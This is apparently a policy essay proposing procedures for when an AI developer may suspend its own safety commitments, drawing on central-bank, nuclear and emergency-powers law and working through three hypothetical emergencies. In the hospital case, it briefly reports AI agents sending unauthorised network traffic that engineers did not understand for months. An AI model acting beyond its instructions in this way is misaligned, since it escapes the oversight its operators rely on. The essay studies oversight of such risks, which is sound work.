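The US central bank's emergency lending rules are more useful for the later stages of a suspension, when there is time for two bodies to act. The Federal Reserve's *Emergency Credit* explains that its Board may authorise such lending only in "unusual and exigent circumstances", and that the Treasury Secretary must approve the programme. Lenders must obtain evidence that participants can't get adequate credit from other banks. At least five Board members must vote in favour unless US government or agency securities back the loans. The Dodd-Frank Act, Congress's response to the 2008 financial crisis, introduced the requirement for Treasury approval (Federal Reserve, 2015).

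So financial experts judge whether the lending is necessary, and a member of an elected president's cabinet shares responsibility for the risk to the public. When an AI developer wants to suspend a safety commitment, an external reviewer could establish whether the safeguard was blocking urgent help, and a public authority could decide whether that help was worth the danger.

The lending law also provides for absences. If five Board members can't act in time, as few as two may approve a loan, but the U.S. Code requires every available member to take part and agree. A panel of AI reviewers could use the same rule, so that a developer couldn't seek approval on a holiday weekend and rely on the one reviewer who answered.

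Emergency lending by the Federal Reserve differs from an AI suspension in two ways. The Federal Reserve lends to others, whereas a developer that approves its own suspension is both applicant and approver. Emergency lending must also be open to a broad group, which makes it harder to rescue one favoured firm, while an AI suspension should cover as few users as possible. A developer could use a narrow suspension to favour its best customers, so it should choose the exempted users by a published test, such as which hospitals are treating the most patients in an outbreak.

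### Reasons, names and objections

Written reasons make the decision-maker explain what harm the safeguard is causing, which gives a later reviewer a claim to test. Naming the decision-maker prevents responsibility from being spread across a committee. Rosenbacke and colleagues would require the record to exist before anyone acts, and they want the named person to be senior enough to be meaningfully accountable.

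Writing down the reasons may take half an hour, which a reactor operator doesn't have but most AI developers would. A more serious problem is that people who fear blame may refuse a suspension that would save lives. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. They propose judging decision-makers by whether they disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty and answered warnings in writing, rather than by whether the decision turned out well.

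The usual failure is that someone fills in the reasons later as a formality. An inspector can look for identical paragraphs in the records of different suspensions, a document created after the safeguard was suspended, or the signature of someone too junior to have refused.

Recording dissent preserves what people inside the company knew at the time, so executives can't later claim that nobody foresaw the problem. It also slows the decision and creates evidence that a court might use against the company, so lawyers may discourage it. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that if a company logs an objection only after acting, the record will show that someone heard it, but not that it could have changed the decision. They suggest counting how many decisions changed after a challenge. If a developer has suspended commitments twenty times and no objection ever changed the terms, its staff have probably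 stopped objecting.

A developer can reduce this risk by assigning someone to argue against each suspension. The Catholic Church did this for about four centuries with its devil's advocate, who argued against candidates for sainthood. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that after the Church stripped the office of its power in 1983, it created saints faster than ever. This suggests that the official had been holding back some canonizations, though, as they say, it doesn't show whether the decisions got better or worse.

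Staff need protection if they are to object honestly. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers how the US government might run a single project to build AI that matches people at every mental task. It proposes a channel for dissent that must resolve a concern rather than just report it. A surrogate would represent the objector, who could stay anonymous. A company could appoint a surrogate just as easily as a government project could.

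Protecting objectors has drawbacks and limits. Some complaints will be mistaken, and an anonymous objector is harder to question. In a team of four engineers, using a surrogate may not hide the objector's identity. A company can also punish someone without dismissing them, by moving them off important work or leaving them out of meetings. Reviewers should therefore check what happened to objectors' pay, duties and access over the following year, and interview those who left. If nobody has ever used the channel, reviewers should ask staff whether they know about it and trust it.

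### What a suspension may cover

A narrow suspension limits the damage if the claim of an emergency is wrong. It should specify the safeguard, the users, the type of request and the dates. Somebody has to verify each user, and the limits may exclude people who need help. When a suspension does not stay narrow, it is usually because the developer gradually adds users, first another hospital and then a university laboratory. The developer should be able to see this in its logs. If the number of exempted accounts triples while the number of patients stays flat, the exemption no longer serves its original purpose.

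Some commitments should stay in force in any emergency. Under Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, a state may suspend some obligations in a public emergency that "threatens the life of the nation", but only as far as the situation strictly requires. It may never suspend certain others, including the bans on torture and slavery. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, added in 2001 that a state may not weaken the procedures that protect these rights.

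An AI developer's equivalent list should begin with the suspension procedure, because a company that can suspend its duty to notify outsiders, or its protection of objectors, can escape every other limit. The list should also forbid publishing a dangerous model's weights as an emergency measure and turning off the logs that record events during a suspension.

The comparison with human rights is limited because a developer may discover that a safeguard it thought essential is itself dangerous, whereas governments don't need torture to respond to an emergency such as a flood. For example, a monitoring tool might contain a flaw that lets attackers in. The list should therefore forbid outcomes, such as running a dangerous model with no record of its use, and leave the developer free to replace particular tools.

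A list of absolute prohibitions reduces flexibility, and a rare emergency might require something it forbids. The list can also be meaningless if a company includes only things it would never want to do. The clearest sign of failure is an amendment that shortens the list or narrows a definition shortly before a suspension.

When a developer suspends a safeguard, it should take other measures to reduce the added danger. The NRC has a detailed procedure for this, which is also the closest existing model for the whole process of an AI suspension. Sometimes a rule would force a nuclear plant to shut down for no safety benefit, but the plant doesn't face the immediate danger that would let it depart from the rule without approval. Under *Notices of Enforcement Discretion* (2023), the NRC may then agree not to enforce the rule for a short time. The plant must show that it couldn't reasonably have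 avoided the problem and that there is no time to amend its licence. It must also take compensatory measures, such as running fire patrols or stopping other maintenance. The NRC does its own risk assessment, and its inspectors check the plant's claims as far as they can.

The NRC also sets a numerical limit on the extra risk. To calculate it, engineers take the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core with the equipment out of service, subtract the normal yearly chance, and multiply the difference by the length of the exemption:

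Added risk = (yearly chance with the fault − normal yearly chance) × years

The added chance of core damage over the exemption period should be no more than 5 in 10 million. If a fault raises the yearly chance of core damage by 1 in 20,000, the plant reaches that limit in a little under four days. Compensatory measures that halve the increase would extend this to just over a week. The plant can also justify the exemption with a qualitative argument. A separate, stricter limit applies to large early releases of radiation.

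Nobody can yet calculate with anything like this precision the chance that an unscreened model will help someone make a weapon. But a developer can limit exposure by restricting how many hospitals it exempts and for how long. Exempting ten hospitals for 14 days amounts to 140 hospital-days, while exempting 5,000 hospitals for one day amounts to 5,000. Fewer hospital-days don't guarantee less danger, since one malicious user may be enough to cause harm, but counting them would make it harder to describe a large suspension as small because it was short.

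A developer that switches off biology screening for doctors could verify each doctor's identity, limit the number of questions, and have biologists read the exempted conversations every few hours. This takes skilled staff and may expose patients' information. It also protects less well than screening, because the biologists read a conversation only after the model has answered. The external reviewer can test the substitute by sending suspicious questions through an exempted account and measuring how long the developer takes to respond. The substitute isn't working if nobody notices the questions for two days or if unread conversations are piling up.

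### Making sure it ends

Automatic expiry restores the safeguard if nobody acts. The developer must then find a reason to continue the suspension, whereas otherwise an outsider would have to find out about it and campaign to end it. Where possible, the developer should put the expiry date into the software, so that the safeguard comes back on without an order. However, a suspension may lapse while people still need it, particularly if the official who could renew it is ill or busy.

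The NRC's procedure has several rules to keep exemptions from running past their deadlines. A plant must obey its licence while the regulator considers its request, and the regulator can extend an exemption only before it expires. The regulator can also end an exemption early for any reason, after which the plant has six hours to explain how it will return to compliance. For hospitals, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Temporary waivers applicable to hospitals* lets officials extend a waiver of the conditions for taking part in federal health programmes only if this wouldn't endanger patients, a test that would suit AI.

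But an expiry date is a weak safeguard if the person who wanted the emergency can renew it alone. Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 partly because four declared emergencies were still in force, the oldest from 1933. Under the act, an emergency ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it. By 2025 more than 40 emergencies were in force. President Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and presidents were still renewing it 45 years later.

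Most of these emergencies support sanctions against foreign governments, groups or individuals, and many of the sanctions may be sensible. But under the act, Congress was supposed to consider every six months whether to end each emergency, and it mostly didn't. Congress could originally end an emergency without the president's consent. The Supreme Court invalidated that kind of power in 1983, so Congress changed the act, and it now needs a two-thirds majority in each chamber to end an emergency against the president's wishes. In 2019 it voted twice to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and he vetoed both resolutions.

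Suspensions of AI safety commitments could become routine in the same way, and probably faster, because the public would pay less attention. The signs would be renewal notices that copy the previous one, suspensions that never get narrower, and a growing number of suspensions in force at once. A developer should publish how many are in force.

Bruce Ackerman, a law professor at Yale, proposed gradually raising the vote needed to renew emergency powers in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), an article written after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The president could act alone for a week or two while Congress met. A simple majority could then continue the emergency for a short period. After that, an extension would need 60% of the votes for two months, 70% for the next two and 80% from then on. A president with a slim majority could respond to an attack, but couldn't keep emergency powers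 for years without persuading much of the opposition. South Africa's constitution has a simpler version, which requires a majority of the National Assembly for the first extension and 60% for later ones.

A panel of five AI reviewers could require three votes for the first renewal, four for the second and all five after that. One stubborn reviewer could then eventually end a justified suspension. That risk is tolerable if the developer has had months to publicly propose a permanent change through its ordinary procedure.

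Ackerman's scheme depends on an opposition. Members of a rival party have their own reasons to vote no, whereas five experts who all work closely with AI companies might agree every time. Some of the panel should come from groups that bear the risk, such as public health bodies, and the developer shouldn't choose them. A long series of unanimous renewals would be a reason to look at how the panel was appointed.

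Short deadlines also matter less if the decider can change the underlying rule. The U.S. Code lets the Federal Reserve suspend banks' reserve requirements for up to 30 days and then renew the suspension for up to 15 days at a time. In March 2020 the Federal Reserve instead amended its rules to reduce the requirements to zero, with no end date. It had a good explanation, since banks already held plenty of reserves and the requirements no longer had much effect. But an AI developer with a weaker explanation could also amend its commitments instead of suspending them. Any amendment that loosens a suspended safeguard should need at least the approvals required to renew the suspension.

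### Telling outsiders

Notifying an outside body establishes when the suspension began and gives someone a chance to object while it can still make a difference. It also takes staff away from the emergency for a few minutes and creates another place from which information could leak. The one-hour deadline in the nuclear rules is realistic if the first message only has to identify the safeguard, the users and the person in charge.

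Someone has to be available to receive an urgent message. The NRC has an operations centre for this, but an AI developer and its reviewer would have to agree in advance on who would answer at night. Hastings-Woodhouse describes an American precedent for urgent warnings, a system called CRITIC that carries intelligence about national security threats to top officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

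Comparing the developer's logs with the reviewer's inbox will show whether the notice requirement is working. The reviewer should receive notice soon after each suspension begins, and should reply to it. It is a serious failure if the reviewer first learns of a suspension from a journalist. The UN treaty requires states to give notice both when they start suspending their obligations and when they stop. During the Covid-19 pandemic, far fewer governments sent these notices than declared emergencies, so someone must also be responsible for pursuing those who fail to notify.

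The public should learn about the suspension too, though not necessarily every detail. A detailed account could show an attacker which questions the model will now answer. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose publishing a summary while an outside supervisor keeps the evidence and the names of objectors. The contents of a record could be kept secret, but never its existence, and anything withheld would need a stated reason and duration.

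This rule is sometimes difficult to apply to AI because knowing that a safeguard is off would help an attacker. The developer could then delay publication until the safeguard was back, as long as the external reviewer agreed and the delay had its own end date. This should be rare because it leaves the public uninformed during the most dangerous days. Sealing has gone wrong if the sealed part keeps growing, the dates for unsealing pass without a release, or the reviewer objects to what the developer has removed.

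### Judging it afterwards

A review gives people a reason to follow the other rules, because they know someone will examine what they did, but it takes staff time and may reveal embarrassing mistakes. When the NRC agrees not to enforce a rule for a few days, it still considers penalties for whatever caused the problem. Similarly, a developer that had neglected its screening software for a year might deserve both permission to bypass it during an epidemic and a fine for the neglect.

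Instead of fining a developer, reviewers could require it to seek outside permission before every suspension for the next year. This would suit a developer that had misused its power to act before getting permission. Dismissing an executive who hid a warning might be right, but dismissing one who made a reasonable decision that ended badly would teach other executives to refuse every suspension.

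A review has failed if the same recommendation appears in two reports, or if the reviewers include people who approved the suspension. Ackerman would give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee an emergency. An AI review panel has no equivalent of opposition parties, but the developer's critics could nominate some members.

### A model procedure with a clock

The following procedure is an illustration, not an existing or proposed rule. It combines the safeguards above and assumes that the developer has written them into its safety framework. Time is counted from when the developer turns the safeguard off.

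| Time | Who acts | What they must do | If they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the start | Chief executive or named deputy, and the engineer responsible for the safeguard | Sign the reasons, scope, substitute protections and end date, and record any objections | The safeguard stays on |
| Within 1 hour | Developer | Notify the external reviewer and the public authority | The safeguard returns |
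| Within 24 hours | Developer | Publish a summary and give the reviewer the sealed evidence | The reviewer publishes the fact of the suspension |
| Within 72 hours | External reviewer | Confirm the suspension in writing, narrow it or refuse it | The suspension lapses |
| By day 14 | Public authority | Approve any continuation, for no more than 14 days at a time | The suspension lapses |
| Within 90 days | People who took no part in the earlier decisions | Publish a review, with consequences | The developer may not act first again until they do |

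The developer may act first only if the suspension is reversible. If the suspension could do lasting harm, the reviewer must confirm the facts and the public authority must approve before the developer lifts the safeguard. The procedure does not apply to commitments on the list of those that may never be suspended.

A developer should go through its safeguards with the reviewer before any crisis and mark those it may switch off provisionally, for which users and for how long, so that it doesn't have to decide during one whether a suspension is reversible. The list might allow biology screening to be switched off for a few identified doctors, but not for the general public. The list is the weakest point in the procedure, because a mistake in it could cause permanent harm before anyone outside the developer has looked at the case.

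The developer must also not be able to extend a suspension by letting it lapse and starting another. If it began a new 72-hour suspension every Monday, the safeguard would be off for three days out of seven without outside approval. After a lapse or a refusal, the developer should need the reviewer's consent before it suspends the same commitment again. Under a similar NRC rule, a plant can't use the emergency route for a change that the regulator has already rejected on technical grounds.

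The deadlines are judgement calls that nobody has tested on AI. Seventy-two hours gives a reviewer who hears about a suspension on Friday evening until Monday evening to examine it. Fourteen days gives an authority time to hear from both sides. A cyberattack might justify shorter limits. If the authority continues a suspension, each later renewal should need both the authority's approval and a larger majority of the reviewers.

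In the United States, no federal regulator has the legal power to give the approval required by day 14. Until one does, a developer that adopted this procedure would have to restore the safeguard that day, even if the emergency continued. This would sometimes be the wrong result, but it is safer than letting the developer extend its own permission. It would also give the developer and its customers a reason to ask Congress to give a regulator this power.

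Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a power to stop an AI system is only a claim until someone has used or tested it. The same is true of the power to restore a safeguard, so the developer should rehearse the whole procedure at least twice a year, including an unannounced call to the reviewer in the middle of the night and a check that the screen comes back on.

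## Three claimed emergencies worked through

The three cases are hypothetical, and any figure without a named source is an assumption. In each, the developer has written the model procedure into its safety framework and an external reviewer is on call. A civilian regulator also has the power to approve suspensions, which no US regulator has today. Hour 0 is when the claim of an emergency reaches the developer. The procedure's deadlines start later, when the developer turns the safeguard off.

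### A rival's release in ten days

A developer sells a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. The developer's safety framework promises a screen that blocks requests for attack code from everyone except vetted customers. An investor tells one of the developer's executives that a rival will release an equally capable model in ten days with no screen. The executive wants to remove the developer's screen for all customers before then. The rumour is true, but nobody at the developer can know that yet.

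| | Hour 0 | Hour 72 | Day 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | One investor's word and its own sales forecast | A second source, who may have heard it from the first | Four days of its own tests on the rival's model |
| External reviewer | How well the developer's screen works | Whether removing the screen would help anyone defend themselves | Public tests of the rival's model |
| Regulator | The developer's report of the rumour | The rival's confidential answer about its plans | Any early reports of attacks that used the rival's model |
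| Court | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, unless someone has sued |

Three days is too short to learn much about someone else's unreleased model. OpenAI needed 25 days to determine whether its own model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for hacking.

A rumour can also be right about a model but wrong about its safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a model for finding exploitable flaws on November 5. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), OpenAI said the model outperformed Astra on most hacking tasks. An October rumour that a stronger hacking model was coming would have been right, but OpenAI offered the model first to a limited number of customers, with extra identity checks and monitoring.

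If the developer decided alone, it would probably remove the screen to protect its sales. The reviewer would refuse by hour 72, because removing one company's screen does not stop attacks that use another company's model. The regulator would also refuse, and it could ask the rival about its plans.

If the regulator could also stop models, it could act against the rival, the source of the danger. But the effects of mistakenly stopping a model could outlast the whole case. After the June order against Anthropic's models, users waited 19 days to get them back, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

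Keeping the screen by mistake might cost the developer $30 million in sales over two weeks, while removing it by mistake would let people obtain attack code that the developer can't take back. Engadget's *AI found a hole in Java, and it starts with 'AAAAAAAA...'* describes how Calif, a security start-up, used OpenAI's technology to find a flaw in Java, a programming language that about 90% of Fortune 500 companies use. The researchers needed about an hour to find the flaw and two more to build a working attack, according to Cybernews' *Hackers could hijack corporate servers through critical Java flaw affecting Jira* (2026). Equally skilled criminals could therefore build a working attack within a single unscreened day.

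Even proof that the rumour was true would not justify removing the screen. The public would gain almost nothing to set against that risk.

Since nobody can take back attack code once it is released, the model procedure would require both the reviewer and the regulator to approve the suspension beforehand, and both would refuse. Without a suspension, the developer could still use its existing exception to vet more defenders quickly, so that they could look for flaws before the rival's customers did.

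The procedure works less well at establishing the facts. A reviewer who also works inside the rival might know whether a coming release will have comparable safeguards, but be bound to keep that secret. The two companies could agree in advance to let the reviewer answer that one question. Their lawyers would need to check that competition law allows this.

If the rumour were false, the developer would still have the same information at hour 0, and probably at hour 72 unless the rival answered the regulator. If it removed its screen early, it would be the only company selling such a model unscreened. The rival might then hear about it and drop its own screen, which would make the rumour true. If the developer waited, it would learn the truth by day 10. A false rumour removes the urgency of vetting more defenders, but the decision about the screen is the same whether the rumour is true or false.

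### An attack spreading through hospitals

On a Saturday at noon, criminals have locked 60 hospitals out of their patient records, and the attack is spreading. A developer has a new model that finds and repairs software flaws better than anything on sale. The developer has promised 21 days of outside review before any release, and the reviewers have finished day 5. A hospital association asks for immediate access to the model. The developer has never set up identity checks for the model, so it can't give defenders access without also giving it to anyone who signs up and claims to be one.

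| | Hour 0 | Hour 72 | Day 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The hospitals' requests and five days of test results | How the new model and an older one handle a sample of the attackers' code | Which hospitals recovered without the new model |
| External reviewer | Which tests remain | Whether the new model did better on the sample | Nearly all the test results |
| Regulator | How many hospitals are affected | How fast the attack is spreading and whether a repair exists | Perhaps a private suspicion about who is responsible |
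| Court | Nothing | One side's documents, if someone has applied | Written arguments from both sides |

Hospitals have little time to wait for a decision. ITPro's *Hospital cyber attacks are increasingly hitting patient care* (2026) reports a Black Book Research survey that asked 284 European hospital cybersecurity buyers how long their hospitals could run safely without core health records. While 59% were confident about 24 hours, 32% were confident about 48 hours and only 14% about 72 hours. These are opinions, and many of the hospitals had never rehearsed a full shutdown. But if the estimates are roughly right, a reviewer who used all 72 hours would answer after most hospitals had become unsafe.

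Finding out who is responsible takes much longer. Attackers overheated refrigerators in about 700 French supermarkets on October 12, and France publicly blamed Iran 28 days later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *France blames Iran for last month's cyberattack on supermarket fridges* (2026). Microsoft had privately reached the same view at least two weeks before France's announcement, according to Reuters reporting in The New Arab's *France accuses Iran of cyberattack on European fridges*. Cybernews' *France points the finger at Iran over fridge attacks* cites a journalist's report that US intelligence agencies still had only low confidence that Iran was responsible.

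Investigators of another attack, on a group of British schools, published their findings 45 days after it ended and still couldn't say how the criminals had got in (Infosecurity Magazine's *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate* (2026)). Whoever decides should not make access depend on knowing the attacker. It is enough to know that hospitals can't treat patients safely and that the model would help.

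The decider should also ask what hospitals can do without the model. When hackers reached the refrigerators of three French blood banks in early November, alerts warned the staff, who moved the blood to refrigerators that weren't connected. Officials disabled remote access and had the situation under control about three days after the attack began, according to *French blood banks hit alongside cyberattack on European supermarkets* (2026). Hospital staff can't move locked records the way the blood banks moved blood. But once a repair exists, hospitals may not need a new model to install it. U.S. hospitals were already checking their systems and installing Oracle's fix for the Java flaw a day after a federal warning, according to Inquisitr's *U.S. hospitals patch Java flaw that could allow remote attacks* (2026).

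Assume, for a rough calculation, that each day without records causes 0.05 deaths per hospital, and that the model would restore records two days sooner at each of the 60 hospitals. Access would then save 6 lives (60 × 2 × 0.05). But if attackers also signed up and used the model to shut down 200 more hospitals for a week, 70 people would die (200 × 7 × 0.05). Open access is worth the risk only if the chance of such an attack is below about 9% (6 ÷ 70), and nobody could be confident that a sign-up page would keep it that low.

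The developer would probably open the model within hours, partly because it sincerely wants to help and partly because refusing would look terrible. The reviewer would refuse open access and ask for a list of named users. The regulator might approve too much, because it can see the patients in danger but not the victims of a later attack. A court would struggle to hear experts before day 3.

The model procedure doesn't allow open access, because whatever attackers learn or build with the AI model can't be taken back. On the assumptions above, refusing open access leads to 6 more deaths if no attackers would have signed up. Refusing is still the better decision when nobody can tell who is signing up.

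The answer changes if the developer can limit access to named defenders. O'Brien and colleagues suggest using a list of pre-approved customers to restrict a model, and such a list could also be used to grant access. If the developer had checked 30 hospital security teams and the national cybersecurity agency in advance, the chance of misuse might fall to 1%. The expected loss would then be 0.7 lives, compared with 6 saved.

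The timeline would look like this:

- **Hour 6:** The chief executive's deputy and the responsible engineer sign the order. The 31 named teams get access for finding and repairing flaws, and the developer logs everything they do. The outside review continues.
- **Hour 7:** The reviewer and the regulator have received notice.
- **Hour 30:** The developer has published a summary and given the reviewer the evidence.
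- **Hour 78:** The reviewer has confirmed, narrowed or ended the access.
- **Day 14:** The regulator decides whether access may continue until the outside review ends on day 16.

Letting the developer act first matters here. The model would save two days, and if each day of delay loses one of them, waiting until hour 72 for the reviewer would lose the whole benefit.

The model could also misbehave inside a hospital network, since the reviewers haven't finished testing whether it stays within its instructions, and its developer might be slow to notice. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from its agents in May 2026 but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. The defenders should therefore run the model on copies of hospital systems, and a person should install each repair.

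The procedure has weaknesses even with named defenders. A small hospital without a security team won't be on the list, though the national agency could pass repairs on to it. According to The Vanguard USA, some security researchers already complain that limits on OpenAI's programme for defenders leave them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without safeguards. An American developer would have no regulator to approve an extension, so it would have to close access from day 14 until the review ended on day 16, for no safety reason.

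### A ministry's 48-hour demand

Missiles are hitting a country's ports. A developer has promised in its framework that its model will not choose and attack targets unless a person approves each attack. The defence ministry says incoming missiles leave no time for approval. It demands that the developer lift the restriction for all weapons within 48 hours, or it will cancel the developer's contracts and ban the ministry's suppliers from using the model. The civilian regulator is independent of the ministry.

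| | Hour 0 | Hour 72 | Day 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The demand, and tests that never involved missiles | Simulation results, if the ministry supplied data, and whether it carried out its threat | What refusing or agreeing has cost so far |
| External reviewer | The model's general error rates | Its error rate in the simulation | Records of any use the regulator allowed |
| Regulator | The ministry's written request, including the secret part | Evidence from both sides | Whether the attacks are continuing |
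| Court | Nothing | A lawsuit, if the developer has filed one | Early arguments, and perhaps a temporary order |

A court is unlikely to settle this by hour 48. In the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, the first ruling came 27 days after the Pentagon's deadline. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled on September 25, 210 days after the deadline.

That court's reasoning also weakens the position of a developer that refuses. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) reports that the court held that training restrictions into a model could count as manipulating a product, one of the grounds for treating a supplier as a risk. The judges didn't doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but they said the definition depended on "what Anthropic does, not why", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).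 The ruling let the Pentagon stop using Anthropic's models but didn't order the company to remove the restrictions.

The regulator should check whether the ministry's conduct fits its deadline. In March the Pentagon declared that an urgent national security interest required immediate action against Anthropic, then allowed 180 days to remove the company's products from its systems. These may be consistent, because replacing military software is slow. But the regulator could ask the ministry what would happen if the 48-hour deadline passed, and whether its weapons could use the unrestricted model by then.

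The decision should depend heavily on the error rate. Suppose 500 harmless aircraft and other objects cross the defended area each day, and the model mistakes one in 2,000 for a missile. It would fire at something harmless an average of 3.5 times in two weeks. If the model were limited to airspace closed to civilian flights, where only 20 harmless objects appear each day, that average would fall to 0.14.

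If people alone would miss 7 of 140 missiles in those two weeks and the model would miss 3, refusing would let four more missiles through. Those four could kill hundreds of people, as could one mistaken launch at an airliner, and nobody could reverse either mistake.

A developer deciding alone might refuse, as Anthropic did in February, but a company that depended on one defence contract might give in. The reviewer would oppose lifting the restriction for all weapons but could support the limited use if the simulation went well. An independent regulator would probably approve only the limited use, for 14 days, with a person able to switch the system off. If a court ruled at all, it would probably defer to the military's assessment of the danger.

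Because a launch is irreversible, the restriction would stay unless the reviewer and the regulator both approved the suspension within the 48 hours. The model procedure helps by narrowing a demand about all weapons to a question about missiles in closed airspace, which can be partly answered with a simulation. It also puts the ministry's request in writing.

The procedure has a serious practical problem, because the ministry may control who can see secret military data. The ministry could prevent a proper review by refusing to clear the reviewer, then blame the reviewer for the delay. The government should therefore clear at least two of the reviewer's staff before any crisis. The procedure also can't stop the ministry from punishing a refusal, and it doesn't override a law that compels the developer to comply. A developer acting under such a law should say publicly that it is obeying an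 order, so that nobody mistakes the change for its own decision.

If the regulator answers to the minister making the demand, its approval is no longer an independent check, even though the missiles and the error rate are the same. The reviewer could still refuse, but the only remaining check on a ministry at war would then be a small private body with little protection from pressure.

A judge whom the minister can't dismiss should then take the regulator's place. The judge would need to be on call, and would have to see the secret evidence and hear a lawyer argue against the request within the 48 hours. The judge might still defer too much to the ministry, but could at least insist on the limited use and the 14-day end date. Where no such judge is available, the developer should keep the restriction. If the ministry was right about the missiles, people may die because the government had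 not arranged in advance for someone independent to decide.

### The five arrangements side by side

The table assumes the basic version of each case unless it states otherwise.

| | Rival's release | Hospital attack | Ministry's demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | Probably removes its screen because of a rumour | Helps within hours, but may let attackers in | Depends on its leaders and its finances |
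| External reviewer | Refuses, but can't confirm the rival's plans | Refuses open access; too slow if it takes 72 hours | Can measure errors, if the ministry gives it access |
| Regulator | Refuses, and can question the rival | May approve too much under pressure | Approves a limited use; unreliable if it answers to the minister |
| Court | Probably never hears the case | Too late for the first days | Too late, unless a judge is already on call |
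| Divided procedure | The screen stays, and the developer vets more defenders | No open access; named defenders get in by hour 6 if the developer has checked them | Limited use if both approve in time; otherwise the restriction stays |
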